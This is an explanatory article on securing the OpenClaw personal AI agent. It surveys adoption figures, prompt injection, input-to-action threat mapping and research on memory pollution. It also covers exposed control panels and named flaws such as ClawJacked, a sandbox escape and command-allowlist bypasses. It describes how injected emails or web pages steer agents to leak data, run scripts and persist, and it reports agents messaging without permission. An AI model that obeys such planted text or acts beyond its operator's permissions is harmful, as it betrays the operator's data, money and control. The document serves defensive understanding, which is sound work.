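# Securing open-source personal AI agents, and why attackers target them

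## What an always-on personal agent is and how it works

A personal agent is software that lets a large language model act continuously for one person through that person's own accounts and computer. The model itself only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, moving a calendar entry, running a command or buying a train ticket with a card. The operator is the person who installs the agent and whose instructions it should follow. Operators often leave the agent running day and night on a laptop, a spare machine at home or a rented server, and talk to it through the chat apps they already use.

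Scientific American's *OpenClaw* compares personal agents with Siri and Alexa, which handle a fixed range of commands. A personal agent takes a goal, splits it into steps, finds and installs the tools it lacks and tries to get around obstacles. For example, a freelancer might run one on a small server. Her agent reads 80 emails a day, 60 of them from strangers. It can also use her calendar, a web browser, several group chats, the command line, a saved payment card and a few skills (add-on folders of instructions) that other people wrote.

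### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

The best-known open-source agent of this kind is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it on November 24, 2025 under the name Warelay. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then asked him to change the name because it was so close to theirs, according to AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026). Steinberger chose Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. Much of what security researchers wrote in those weeks uses the older names, so anyone searching for early reports will need them.

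The software spread quickly from late January, helped by attention to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in the same week as the first of those two renamings. By spring the audience reached well beyond programmers. OpenClaw's *Press* page lists an April BBC report about Chinese students and retirees lining up at Tencent and Baidu to get their own agents.

On February 14 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, saying that he wanted OpenClaw to stay open source and thought OpenAI was the best place to extend its reach (Fortune, 2026). A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. In its founding announcement of mid-2026, OpenClaw named ten full-time staff and described the foundation as neutral ground for every model and laboratory. That neutrality has some limits, because Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team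 inside OpenAI, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors (the University of Michigan is the largest). The MIT licence probably protects the project's independence better, because it allows anyone to copy and change the code.

Version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. According to OpenClaw's release post, 933 people contributed to it, 569 for the first time, and it contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever merged. The release mainly aimed to make installation easier, and it also included a rebuilt browser app and sessions that several people can share. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports the project's own caveat that 2.0 suits a single operator or a single team, because the sharing controls are a convenience and don't protect users who distrust each other. Reviewers also faulted its security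 defaults. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw v2026.9.3* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a September release that lets operators watch the agent's browser live. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, current in mid-October, added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

### What the adoption figures count

How many people use OpenClaw is harder to establish than the headlines suggest, because the numbers in circulation count different things.

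GitHub stars are the easiest figure to verify but the weakest evidence of use. A star is a bookmark on the site that hosts the project's code. Adding one takes a single click, so the count includes people who never installed the software, and it misses operators without a GitHub account. AFP counted more than 150,000 stars in early February 2026, the total was 247,000 on March 2, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) put it at over 330,000 in May.

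The claim that OpenClaw has more than three million users is poorly sourced. It seems to have first appeared in the news in Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), published on April 19, which says OpenClaw "claims" that many users but gives no source. The *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief* (2026), a compilation from the same month, gives a figure of 3.2 million monthly active users. It attributes the number to third-party estimates in one place and to the project's own blog statistics in another, and it dates the software's launch two months too late. No statement of the figure by the project itself has been found, so it seems reasonable to treat it as unverified for now.

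Running installations matter most for security, since each one is a machine that somebody could attack. VentureBeat put them at 500,000 in the spring of 2026, and Fast Company wrote of half a million systems in June. Operators need no account with the project, so there is no list of sign-ups to check these figures against, but download counts allow a rough check. The April brief reports about 1.65 million downloads a week from npm, a public library of software packages, and the project says it shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before its pause for 2.0, or about three a week. If every installation fetched every release, those downloads would correspond to a little over 500,000 installations. The assumption is crude, because many operators skip updates and automated test systems download packages too, but the result suggests the same order of magnitude.

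Two other numbers are easy to misread. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports 21,639 exposed instances on January 31. Censys scans the public internet, but OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed installations that kept this default. The foundation's announcement reports 4.5 million "new claws" every week without defining a claw. If a claw were an installation, one week would add nine times the press's estimate of the worldwide total. The term presumably refers to something smaller, perhaps individual agents or sessions.

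### One request, from chat message to result

Suppose the freelancer asks her agent on Telegram to find the print shop's latest invoice, tell her what she owes, and put the due date in her calendar. Wang and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components, and the request passes through most of them.

1. Telegram delivers the message to the gateway, the OpenClaw process that connects chat channels, the language model and the tools, and holds the session (the running record of a conversation). A connector converts the message into a common internal format, so that a message from WhatsApp or the browser app would look the same from here on.
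2. The gateway checks whether this sender may use the agent and assigns the message to the right session.
3. The agent runtime, the part of the software that coordinates the work, assembles one long text. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and skills, notes from memory, the recent conversation and the new message. The runtime sends all this to the model, which may run in a vendor's data centre or on the freelancer's own machine.
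4. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that the software carries out. Here it asks for a search of the mailbox. The model has no access to the mailbox itself; the runtime performs the search with the login that the freelancer stored.
5. The runtime adds the print shop's email to the long text and sends the whole thing to the model again. The amount and the date are now part of the input, and the model returns a second tool call, this time for a calendar entry.
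6. Once the calendar has confirmed the entry, the model produces an ordinary sentence with no tool call in it, and the gateway delivers that sentence to Telegram.

One short request thus led to three model calls and two actions. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and acting ReAct. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant in which the model writes a complete plan before taking any action. In the alternating version, whatever a tool returns can change the next step, so the agent can cope when the invoice turns out to be in an attachment. It also means that the print shop's email, which the freelancer did not write, became part of the text the model used to choose its next action.

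### Channels, skills, memory and scheduled runs

A channel is any route by which messages reach the gateway. OpenClaw supports WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Discord, iMessage and several others. In a group chat, every other member's messages can arrive through the same channel as the operator's. According to its store description, reproduced by Similarweb, the Android app is a companion that needs a gateway already running on a computer.

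A skill is a folder of instructions that teaches the agent a task. The main text file contains a description, which helps the model decide when the skill applies, and plain-language directions for doing the work. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and the operator adds others, often from ClawHub, the project's public registry, where attackers have planted malicious ones. If two skills share a name, the one in the agent's current workspace takes precedence over the one that came with the software. Unlike an ordinary plug-in, a skill may have no code in its most important part. The directions go into the model's input as text, and the model acts on them with whatever tools the agent has.

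Persistent memory consists of files that the agent writes and reads again in later sessions. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to supply earlier information each time. A month later, the files can still hold the freelancer's dislike of morning meetings and her accountant's address, along with any false entries.

Scheduled runs start without the operator. A timer or an incoming event wakes the agent, the runtime builds the usual long text around a stored instruction, and the model begins making tool calls. The project's example of a modest workflow is an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. The freelancer's agent might sort her mail every hour, day and night. She can step in if she asks for an invoice and gets a strange answer, but the 60 emails from strangers also arrive at night, when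 nobody is reading the agent's replies.

### Who decides, and who answers for the result

Large companies now sell always-on assistants too. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) lists OpenAI's dots, Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, and notes that one dot can now work on several of the customer's own computers. Access to a local machine therefore no longer separates open-source agents from hosted ones. The more important difference is that the company behind a hosted assistant chooses the model, sets the outer limits of what the assistant may do and fixes faults for all customers at once, while OpenClaw leaves these jobs to the operator.

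Operators can run OpenClaw with many different models. During setup in version 2.0, they can reuse an existing ChatGPT or Claude login, enter a key for another service or choose a model stored on the computer. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page lists 498 models that people have used with the agent through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many vendors. In one monthly snapshot, the most used was Step 5 Preview from the Chinese company StepFun, with almost six times the traffic of the next model. Two operators with the same version of OpenClaw may therefore have agents that respond quite differently to the same malicious email.

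Permissions vary as much. *Agents Unleashed* describes operators who let the agent write to their own files and others who confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. Operators are also responsible for updates, which was a fair amount of work when there were three releases a week.

Steinberger has defended leaving this much to the user. He told AFP in March that he deliberately chose not to make the software simpler, so that people would "stop and read and understand" what prompt injection is before using it. Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it "pretty unrealistic" to expect users to build their own guardrails. Her view looks stronger since version 2.0, which removed much of the difficulty meant to make people stop and read, and attracts newcomers, who are the least likely to do so unprompted.

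The foundation describes its offer as "Your agent, your machine, your rules." This also means that no company is responsible for the whole system. The foundation maintains the code under a licence that disclaims all warranty, a vendor supplies the model on its own terms, a stranger may have written the skill, and the operator combined them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in what a model reads so that it follows them instead of the operator's. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in email, web pages or files. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page, where hidden text tells it to disclose information from its context. If the model complies, the hidden text determines its next steps instead of the request for a summary.

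Older kinds of software can keep instructions and data apart. A mail program displays the words of an email without executing them. A well-built database query has marked slots for outside input, which it treats only as data. A language model instead receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes the next token from all of them. The agent software inserts markers to show where the operator's message ends and a tool's result begins, and vendors train their models to give some positions more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the preference for the operator is a statistical tendency learned in training, which nothing in the software enforces. Wang and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues in which forged markers in outside content blurred these boundaries.

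Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not solve the problem, because useful work often depends on following some of them. The print shop's invoice may ask customers to quote a reference number with their payment, and if the freelancer has told her agent to pay, it should include the number. A request for her client list in the same email would have the same grammar and the same sender. The two requests differ in whether they fit what the freelancer wanted, and the email contains no reliable sign of that.

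### The lethal trifecta

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes prompt injection most dangerous: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, all in one agent. Untrusted content is any text or image the agent reads that someone other than the operator could have created. The freelancer's agent has all three, because her mailbox holds contracts and password resets, strangers write most of her mail, and the agent can send messages and open web pages. An attacker who gets text in front of the model can try to make it collect the private data and send it out, but removing any one of the three closes that route.

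Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* proposes adding persistent memory to the trifecta as a fourth element. Malicious text from an email can stay in the agent's memory files and take effect in a later session, long after the email is gone. This seems a useful addition, though memory affects when an attack happens more than whether it can happen. The trifecta is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only information theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or spend the operator's money doesn't need private data or a way to send it out. Untrusted content and one sufficiently powerful tool are enough, and the freelancer's agent has two such tools, a command line and a payment card.

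## Listing what the agent can reach and who can feed it text

Nearly every useful personal agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so checking for them gives an operator little help in deciding what to change. A map of the installation helps more because it connects each source of outside text with the harm that text could cause. OpenClaw suggests that operators ask who can talk to the agent, where it may act, and what it can touch. These questions don't cover how data can leave the machine, or people who cannot talk to the agent but may still be able to put text in front of it. An operator can cover these too by making four lists.

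### The four lists

1. List what the agent can read. For the freelancer this means her mailbox, her calendar, the files on the server and every site where the agent's browser is logged in. The installation's own files count too. OpenClaw keeps login tokens and full transcripts of past sessions on disk, where any program with access to the files can read them. Agents that share a gateway can also read each other's sessions by default, unless they run in a sandbox, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*.

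2. List what the agent can change. Sending, deleting and buying are easy to think of. Memory files and skill folders are easier to forget, and a change there affects what the agent does next week. The command line needs particular care. As OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns, commands can still create, edit and delete files after the operator has switched off the separate file-editing tools. If the freelancer pairs her laptop with the gateway, the agent may be able to run commands there as well.

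3. For each input, list who can write to it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* makes the point that an agent which only its operator can message still reads search results, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs, and any of these can carry instructions. Group chats are deceptive for a similar reason. An allowlist controls who can set the agent to work, but by default quoted replies and earlier messages from everyone else still go into the model's input. If the freelancer quotes a client's message and asks her agent about it, the client's words go to the model along with hers.

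4. List the routes by which data can leave. Outgoing mail and chat messages are obvious routes. A web request is a less obvious one, because a web address can itself contain data, and opening a page on an attacker's server delivers whatever the address contains. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model from early February, rated the remaining risk of theft by web request as high, since the software blocked requests to internal networks but allowed any external address. Commands can open network connections too, and so can code inside a skill.

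OpenClaw's built-in security audit can help with parts of the second and third lists, for example by flagging chat groups that anyone may use. It can't determine which clients the freelancer trusts, so she has to fill in much of the third list herself.

### Twenty input-to-action pairs

The freelancer's agent has five inputs that outsiders can write to.

| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has her address |
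| Calendar invitations | Anyone whose invitation her calendar accepts |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review there |
| Group chats | Every member, including people whom other members add later |
| Skills | The author, and anyone who takes over the author's account and publishes an update |

It also has four consequential actions: sending mail, running commands, making payments and editing its own memory. Text from all five inputs enters the same context, which the model uses to choose among all four actions. Any input can therefore lead to any action, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. If she removes the command line and the payment card, 5 × 2 = 10 pairs remain.

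Because the number of inputs is multiplied by the number of actions, each new account that adds one of each adds more pairs than the last. Suppose she connects a Slack workspace where clients can post and the agent can reply. She now has six inputs and five actions, or 30 pairs. Ten of those are new. A client's post can lead to any of the four old actions, any of the five old inputs can lead to a Slack message, and a Slack post can lead to another Slack message. An agent with ten accounts of this kind would have 100 pairs.

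Accounts that outsiders can't write to also add risk. If the freelancer gives the agent read-only access to her bookkeeping, the count stays at 20, but each of the five inputs can now lead to the theft of her books by any route on the fourth list. The count for data theft is therefore the number of inputs, times the number of private data stores, times the number of ways to send data out.

Every input pairs with every action only when one agent has them all. Splitting them between two agents, one with three inputs and two actions and the other with the remaining two inputs and two actions, would leave 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 pairs. Agents on the same OpenClaw gateway can message each other by default, so an instruction that reaches one could travel to the other. The split therefore only works if the operator also changes that setting.

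The order in which she removes tools also matters. If she removes the memory-editing tool but leaves the command line, the agent can still edit the same files with a command, so the five pairs that lead to memory remain and the total doesn't fall to 15. Removing the command line first avoids this. Similarly, if she removes the payment tool, the agent may still be able to buy things from a shop where its browser is logged in and her card is on file.

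### Severity and likelihood

The count gives every pair the same weight. A calendar invitation that leads to a false note in memory counts as one pair, and so does an email that leads to a command wiping the server. To set priorities, the operator must also estimate how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point by rating common inputs under worst-case assumptions. It rates email high for how often the agent encounters it and critical for the damage it could do. It rates calendar invitations low for frequency and medium for damage, although both are easy for an attacker to send. Slack and Discord messages have the same ratings as email, but other people in the channel may notice something odd.

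OpenClaw's draft threat model grades 13 threats by likelihood and impact. It ranks direct prompt injection (hostile instructions in a message to the agent) and malicious skills highest, with high likelihood and critical impact. It grades injection through fetched content high on both. These grades are only judgments, and the draft combines them inconsistently. It gives credential theft by a skill and unauthorised commands the same grades, medium likelihood and critical impact, but calls the first a critical risk and the second a high one.

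The ranking also depends on the installation. Only the freelancer and her chat groups can message her agent directly, but strangers send it 60 emails a day. It therefore seems reasonable for her to move email injection above direct-message injection, and to look first at the pairs that connect email with commands and with the payment card.

### What changes when the agent runs all the time

The freelancer's agent also works while she sleeps, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a web page is there to read the answer. If the 60 emails a day from strangers arrive evenly around the clock, about 20 come during an eight-hour night, and the agent can act on all of them before she wakes.

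An agent's background work is hard to see, even when its operator is awake. In the January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues tested, a timer called heartbeat prompted the agent to check its sources. The chat window did not show the agent's tool calls during these checks, and the operator saw no message if nothing seemed to need attention. But the checks ran in the same session as the ordinary conversation, so whatever the agent read remained in the context it used for later answers.

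The team built a private copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, and had five OpenClaw agents browse posts with false claims during background checks. One post recommended a software version with a known security hole. The posts contained no instructions to the agents, so this was misinformation, not prompt injection. The team then asked each agent a related question. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the agent with a bold persona repeated the bad advice 61% of the time and the one with a sceptical persona 17%. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, which helps an attacker who can open several accounts. Access to web search did little to stop the agents from repeating false claims.

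False claims could also outlast the session. When no one asked the agent to save the day's notes, none of the claims reached long-term memory. A casual request to jot down anything interesting saved them in 27% of cases, and other requests saved them in up to 91%, depending on the wording. In later sessions, the saved claims misled the agents up to 76% of the time. By then the agent had often lost track of where a claim came from and could present it as its own knowledge.

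These percentages may not apply to other installations. All five agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the same model graded the answers. OpenClaw has also since replaced heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, but the shared conversation remains. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets a "Proactive check" that runs in the agent's main conversation every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day, and can finish silently. Operators have to opt in to give a job its own fresh context.

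Deliberately planted instructions can persist too. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a malicious web page got the agent to run a script. The script added instructions to the standing text that the model would receive in future sessions, so closing the page would not have removed them. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. Palo Alto Networks suggests that an attacker could more subtly spread an instruction over several harmless-looking messages, which the agent would later piece together from memory, but the company reports no test of this.

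The other problem is what the agent is allowed to do. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway's own machine without asking for approval and with its sandbox off. The project describes the missing approval step as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. The agent's commands can then do anything the account that started the gateway can do. On the freelancer's everyday laptop, that would give the agent access to her documents and the cookies that keep her browser logged in. Her small server has less on its disk to expose, but the logins stored there still give the agent access to her mailbox and calendar.

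### What users and developers report

A list made in advance may miss what goes wrong in practice. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, York University, Toronto, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this, a collection of security complaints about OpenClaw from its users and developers.

They started with more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026. Two language models screened the posts, and human readers kept 162 of the 1,218 that both models flagged. The team also took 358 security-labeled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept the 180 that described a concrete weakness. Two people coded each item independently, agreeing fully on about 97% of items, and a third settled disagreements.

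The coders then labelled each report with one or more entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of types of software flaw. This produced 521 labels in 59 classes, which the researchers grouped into eight categories.

| Category | Labels | Share | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open gateway, or an agent acting beyond its permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files visible to the wrong people |
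| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text steering the model or a tool |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Unsafe skills, plug-ins or installation steps |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Passwords and keys in readable files |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services reachable from the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Runaway loops and unexpected bills |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs or alerts |

Access, exposure and injection together account for 70% of the labels. The most common classes within these groups are improper access control, exposure of sensitive information and improper input validation. Some of the reports involve no attacker. One user's agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, and another agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

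The comments under the Reddit posts contained 543 concrete suggestions for protection, which the researchers sorted into seven groups:

- access control and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs (27%)
- isolating the agent from the rest of the machine (17%)
- monitoring, audit logs and defences that work while the agent runs (14%)
- checking skills and plug-ins before trusting them (12%)
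- careful handling of passwords and keys (10%)
- human approval for risky actions (10%)
- keeping the agent's interfaces off the public network (10%)

The two largest groups make up 44% of the suggestions, and both mainly limit what the agent can do. On the freelancer's map, this means cutting actions before inputs. That fits her situation, because she can do without a payment card more easily than without email. The figures show only how often people recommended a protection, and nobody in the study tested whether it worked.

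The main limit of the study is that it counts reported concerns, not confirmed exploits. A label means that a report contains evidence of a type of weakness, but the researchers did not try to reproduce the attacks. They describe the counts as a snapshot, not a reliable measure of how common each problem is. Reddit posts also received about two labels each on average, compared with roughly one per GitHub issue, so each post tends to weigh more heavily in the counts. A single post that lists five worries can count five times.

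Injection may be underrepresented among the developers' reports. OpenClaw usually closes a report without action if it shows only that planted text steered the model, not that the text got past a login, policy or sandbox. People who know this have less reason to file such a report.

The screening could also have missed posts. A check of 200 posts that both models had rejected found no relevant ones, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. Over nearly 24,000 rejected posts, that would be around 350 missed posts, twice as many as the study kept. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

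### Dividing the system by layer

Many of the access and secrets complaints don't fit into the freelancer's 20 pairs because they describe attacks that don't require the model to read any text. A map of threats by system layer can include these. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published one for OpenClaw in February 2026. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, to OpenClaw's code. It lists 39 threats and rates 11 of them critical.

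| Layer | What it covers in the freelancer's installation | Threats | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The language model, its access keys and the text it receives | 5 | 2 |
| Data operations | Stored logins, transcripts, memory and skill files | 6 | 3 |
| Agent frameworks | Tools, sessions and helper agents | 6 | 2 |
| Deployment and infrastructure | The gateway, the server and the network | 6 | 2 |
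| Evaluation and observability | Logs, alerts and safety tests | 5 | 0 |
| Security and compliance | Rules about who may message the agent | 6 | 1 |
| Agent ecosystem | Plug-ins, ClawHub and other agents | 5 | 1 |

Only two of the 11 critical threats are prompt injection as such. Most of the others involve readable key files, harmful add-ons or a gateway that strangers can reach. An operator who worked only from the 20 pairs could remove half of them and still leave the gateway open to strangers.

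Layers also make it easier to follow an attack through several parts of the system. In Huang's example, an attacker gets in through an exposed gateway, reaches the stored session records and alters the conversation history. The altered history steers the model, which starts helper agents and sends messages to other agents. The freelancer would not find this attack by checking her table cell by cell, because no single step looks like an outsider's email leading straight to a payment.

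Readers should treat Huang's list of defences more cautiously than his list of threats. He counts an encrypted session store among the protections against this chain, but OpenClaw's documentation describes transcripts as files that any process with disk access can read. Several other entries, such as signed skills and tamper-proof logs, are features he thinks the software should have. The freelancer should check each defence in her own installation before she removes the threat it addresses from her map.

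## Break-ins that need no prompt injection

Most of the critical threats on Huang's list don't depend on misleading the model. The attacker reaches the gateway, the files or the command line by routes that web administrators have known about for decades, which may take less effort than prompt injection. Most of these routes have known fixes, so they are a sensible place for an operator to start.

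### Control panels on the public internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a control panel, a web page where the operator can read conversations, change settings and give the agent work. Early versions required no login for connections from the gateway's own machine, treating them all as the operator's. Someone who can already run programs on that machine has little to gain from the panel, so this exemption can seem safe at first.

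The assumption fails behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to another service. Operators may set one up to reach the panel while away. As HackingPassion explains, all the traffic then appears to come from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so the gateway cannot distinguish a remote stranger from the operator at the keyboard. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that login was also off by default until late January 2026, so operators who opened the gateway's port directly had no protection either.

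Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the Australian security firm Dvuln, was among the first to document the problem. On January 25 he and Luis Catacora searched Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, and found about 1,009 panels without a password prompt, according to AI CERTs. HackingPassion reports more than 1,800 panels. Eight of them let anyone run commands and read the configuration, 47 had a working login, and the rest fell in between. The larger total may come from a separate scan by the security company Knostic, which found 1,862 a day later. Whichever total is right, only the eight are clear cases of complete access. Bitdefender notes that many installations were properly secured.

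Attackers found these panels quickly. When Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway, the first probes arrived within minutes. Within hours, attackers were sending messages in the gateway's own protocol, which suggests that they had studied the software.

Later scans found many more exposed installations. SecurityBrief Asia reports a rise from around 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. The starting figure is close to the Shodan count of January 25, so part of the jump may come from a change of scanner. According to Techzine, the security company SecurityScorecard first found 24,034 installations by searching for the panel's page title. It then searched for the panel's icon, and the total had reached 40,214 by the time it finished its report. Exposure also grew during the investigation, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the change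 of method. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reports over 30,000, and CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) gives two later figures.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25 | O'Reilly and Catacora | Panels found through Shodan | about 1,009 |
| January 26 | Knostic | Exposed installations | about 1,862 |
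| January 31 | Censys | Exposed installations | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Matching page titles | 24,034 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Matching icons | 40,214 |
| February 19 | Cheek | Exposed installations | over 30,000 |
| February | Figure repeated by CyberDesserts | Exposed installations | 135,000 |
| March | Independent analysis of Censys data | Live installations | 63,070 |

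The rows don't show growth over time. The drop from 135,000 to 63,070 could mean that operators closed their panels or, equally, that the February figure included machines that were no longer running. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so some machines were probably counted more than once, and only 23,505 of the installations had an active control panel. The March figure would be about one in eight of the half a million installations estimated by the press.

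Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard called 63% of the installations vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breach activity. These links are weak evidence that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. Almost half of the installations ran on Alibaba's cloud, where an address can pass from one customer to another, so some of the activity may have involved previous users of the same addresses.

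Sources disagree about why so many gateways were reachable. SecurityScorecard blames a default that accepts connections from every network, but Oasis Security, which studied the gateway in February, describes a default that accepts only local connections. They may have looked at different versions or installation methods, so checking the setting on a given installation is more reliable than trusting either description.

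The freelancer doesn't need a public panel. She can keep the gateway on its local address and connect through an encrypted tunnel, as the project recommends. To test for exposure, she can switch her phone from Wi-Fi to mobile data and try to open the server's public address, both on the gateway's port (18789) and through any proxy. If the panel opens without a login, a stranger could have used it. She should look for past visitors in the proxy's log, because the gateway may have recorded them all as local.

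### ClawJacked and other named flaws

ClawJacked was a flaw that let any website the operator visited attack the gateway on the same computer, even when the panel was private. In *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, a report for Oasis Security, Luz (2026) traces the flaw to three weaknesses that had to occur together.

Browsers normally stop a web page from reading data that belongs to another site. They don't apply this restriction to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send messages. Instead, the receiving program has to check which site opened the connection. OpenClaw's gateway ran this check only on connections that identified themselves as the control panel or the web chat. A hostile page could skip the check by identifying itself as the command-line tool.

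The gateway also silently approved new devices that connected from the same machine, which was where the browser ran. Finally, it locked out remote visitors for five minutes after ten password attempts in a minute, but this limit did not apply to local connections, so a page in the operator's browser could keep guessing.

In the lab, Luz's team made more than 300 guesses a second. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about half a minute, and a list of 100,000 takes between five and six minutes. But trying every possible password of eight random lowercase letters and digits would take roughly 300 years, because there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, of them. The attack therefore mainly endangered operators who had chosen a memorable password. Those who used the long random token that OpenClaw also supports were much safer, even before the fix.

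A successful guess gave the attacker administrator access, which let them read past conversations, send messages through the operator's chat accounts, edit the agent's memory and add scheduled jobs that would keep running. Chrome, Edge and most Firefox configurations allowed the connection without a warning, while Safari blocked it.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, less than a day after the report. Operators of older versions had little chance of noticing an attack, because the gateway recorded neither the failed guesses nor a request to approve the new device. The best signs of an attack were traces such as an unfamiliar entry in the list of paired devices or a scheduled job the operator had not created.

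ClawJacked is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-25253, an earlier flaw that also let attackers reach a local gateway through the victim's browser. (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue.) Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* credits the discovery of CVE-2026-25253 to a researcher at the company depthfirst, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29. An operator who installed that version and then stopped updating would still have been vulnerable to ClawJacked.

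The same January release fixed CVE-2026-24763, a flaw that allowed escape from the sandbox. Securonix's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* attributes the escape to manipulation of PATH, a setting that tells a computer where to look for programs, and rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Tenable calls it command injection, which means getting a program to run an attacker's text as a command. The two descriptions are probably compatible, with command injection being how an attacker escapes the sandbox. Because the sandbox is off by default, the flaw mattered most to operators who had turned the sandbox on.

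Many operators had not installed these fixes. Securonix cites SecurityScorecard's finding that 78% of exposed installations still ran versions that predated the renaming to OpenClaw, and therefore the January release. The quickest way to test for all of these flaws is to check the version number.

### The pattern in 470 advisories

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, looked for patterns in all 470 security advisories filed against the project between January 31 and April 15, about six a day. An advisory describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. The researchers' first count, in February, covered 190 advisories.

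| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, browsing and commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model receives | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most critical or high-severity flaws, 54 of its 121. Chat channels had almost as many flaws in total because OpenClaw supports many services and their connectors repeated the same mistakes. One of these mistakes, using a changeable name to decide who may command the agent, accounted for 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February count.

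Suppose the freelancer lets a colleague use her agent and adds the colleague's Telegram username to the list of permitted senders. If the colleague later gives up that username, somebody else can register it and gain the same access to the agent. On Nextcloud Talk, another chat service, a stranger could get in just by changing their display name to match an entry on the list. OpenClaw had treated name matching as a feature, with tests to check that it worked. The fixes removed it, so senders are now matched only by the permanent identifier that each service assigns. The freelancer can check her list for names, and a repair tool in OpenClaw converts old Telegram usernames to numeric IDs.

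OpenClaw approved commands by comparing their text with a list of what the operator allowed, but the computer may interpret the same text differently. For example, the rules blocked one option of a sorting program by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened name. The project fixed this and two similar bypasses between February 22 and 24. Each fix closed one gap, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that more will appear as long as the software checks commands by their spelling. They suggest running approved programs directly, without the shell that interprets command text.

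They also show how several moderate flaws can add up to a serious one. In their main example, a tool call could make OpenClaw connect to a gateway at an address the attacker chose and send its login token there. The attacker could then use the token to log in to the real gateway and add programs to the list of approved commands. The agent's next command could then run the attacker's program on the host. Each component trusted the one before it, and none checked the whole sequence.

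This chain needs no login, as Suwansathit and colleagues say, but it does need a tool call that the attacker has shaped, which in practice probably means prompt injection or a malicious skill. The table therefore doesn't show that 97.7% of OpenClaw's flaws are unrelated to injection. Its counts also reflect where researchers looked and what the project accepts as a flaw. The table is better evidence of which parts of the software need frequent updates than of how attackers get in.

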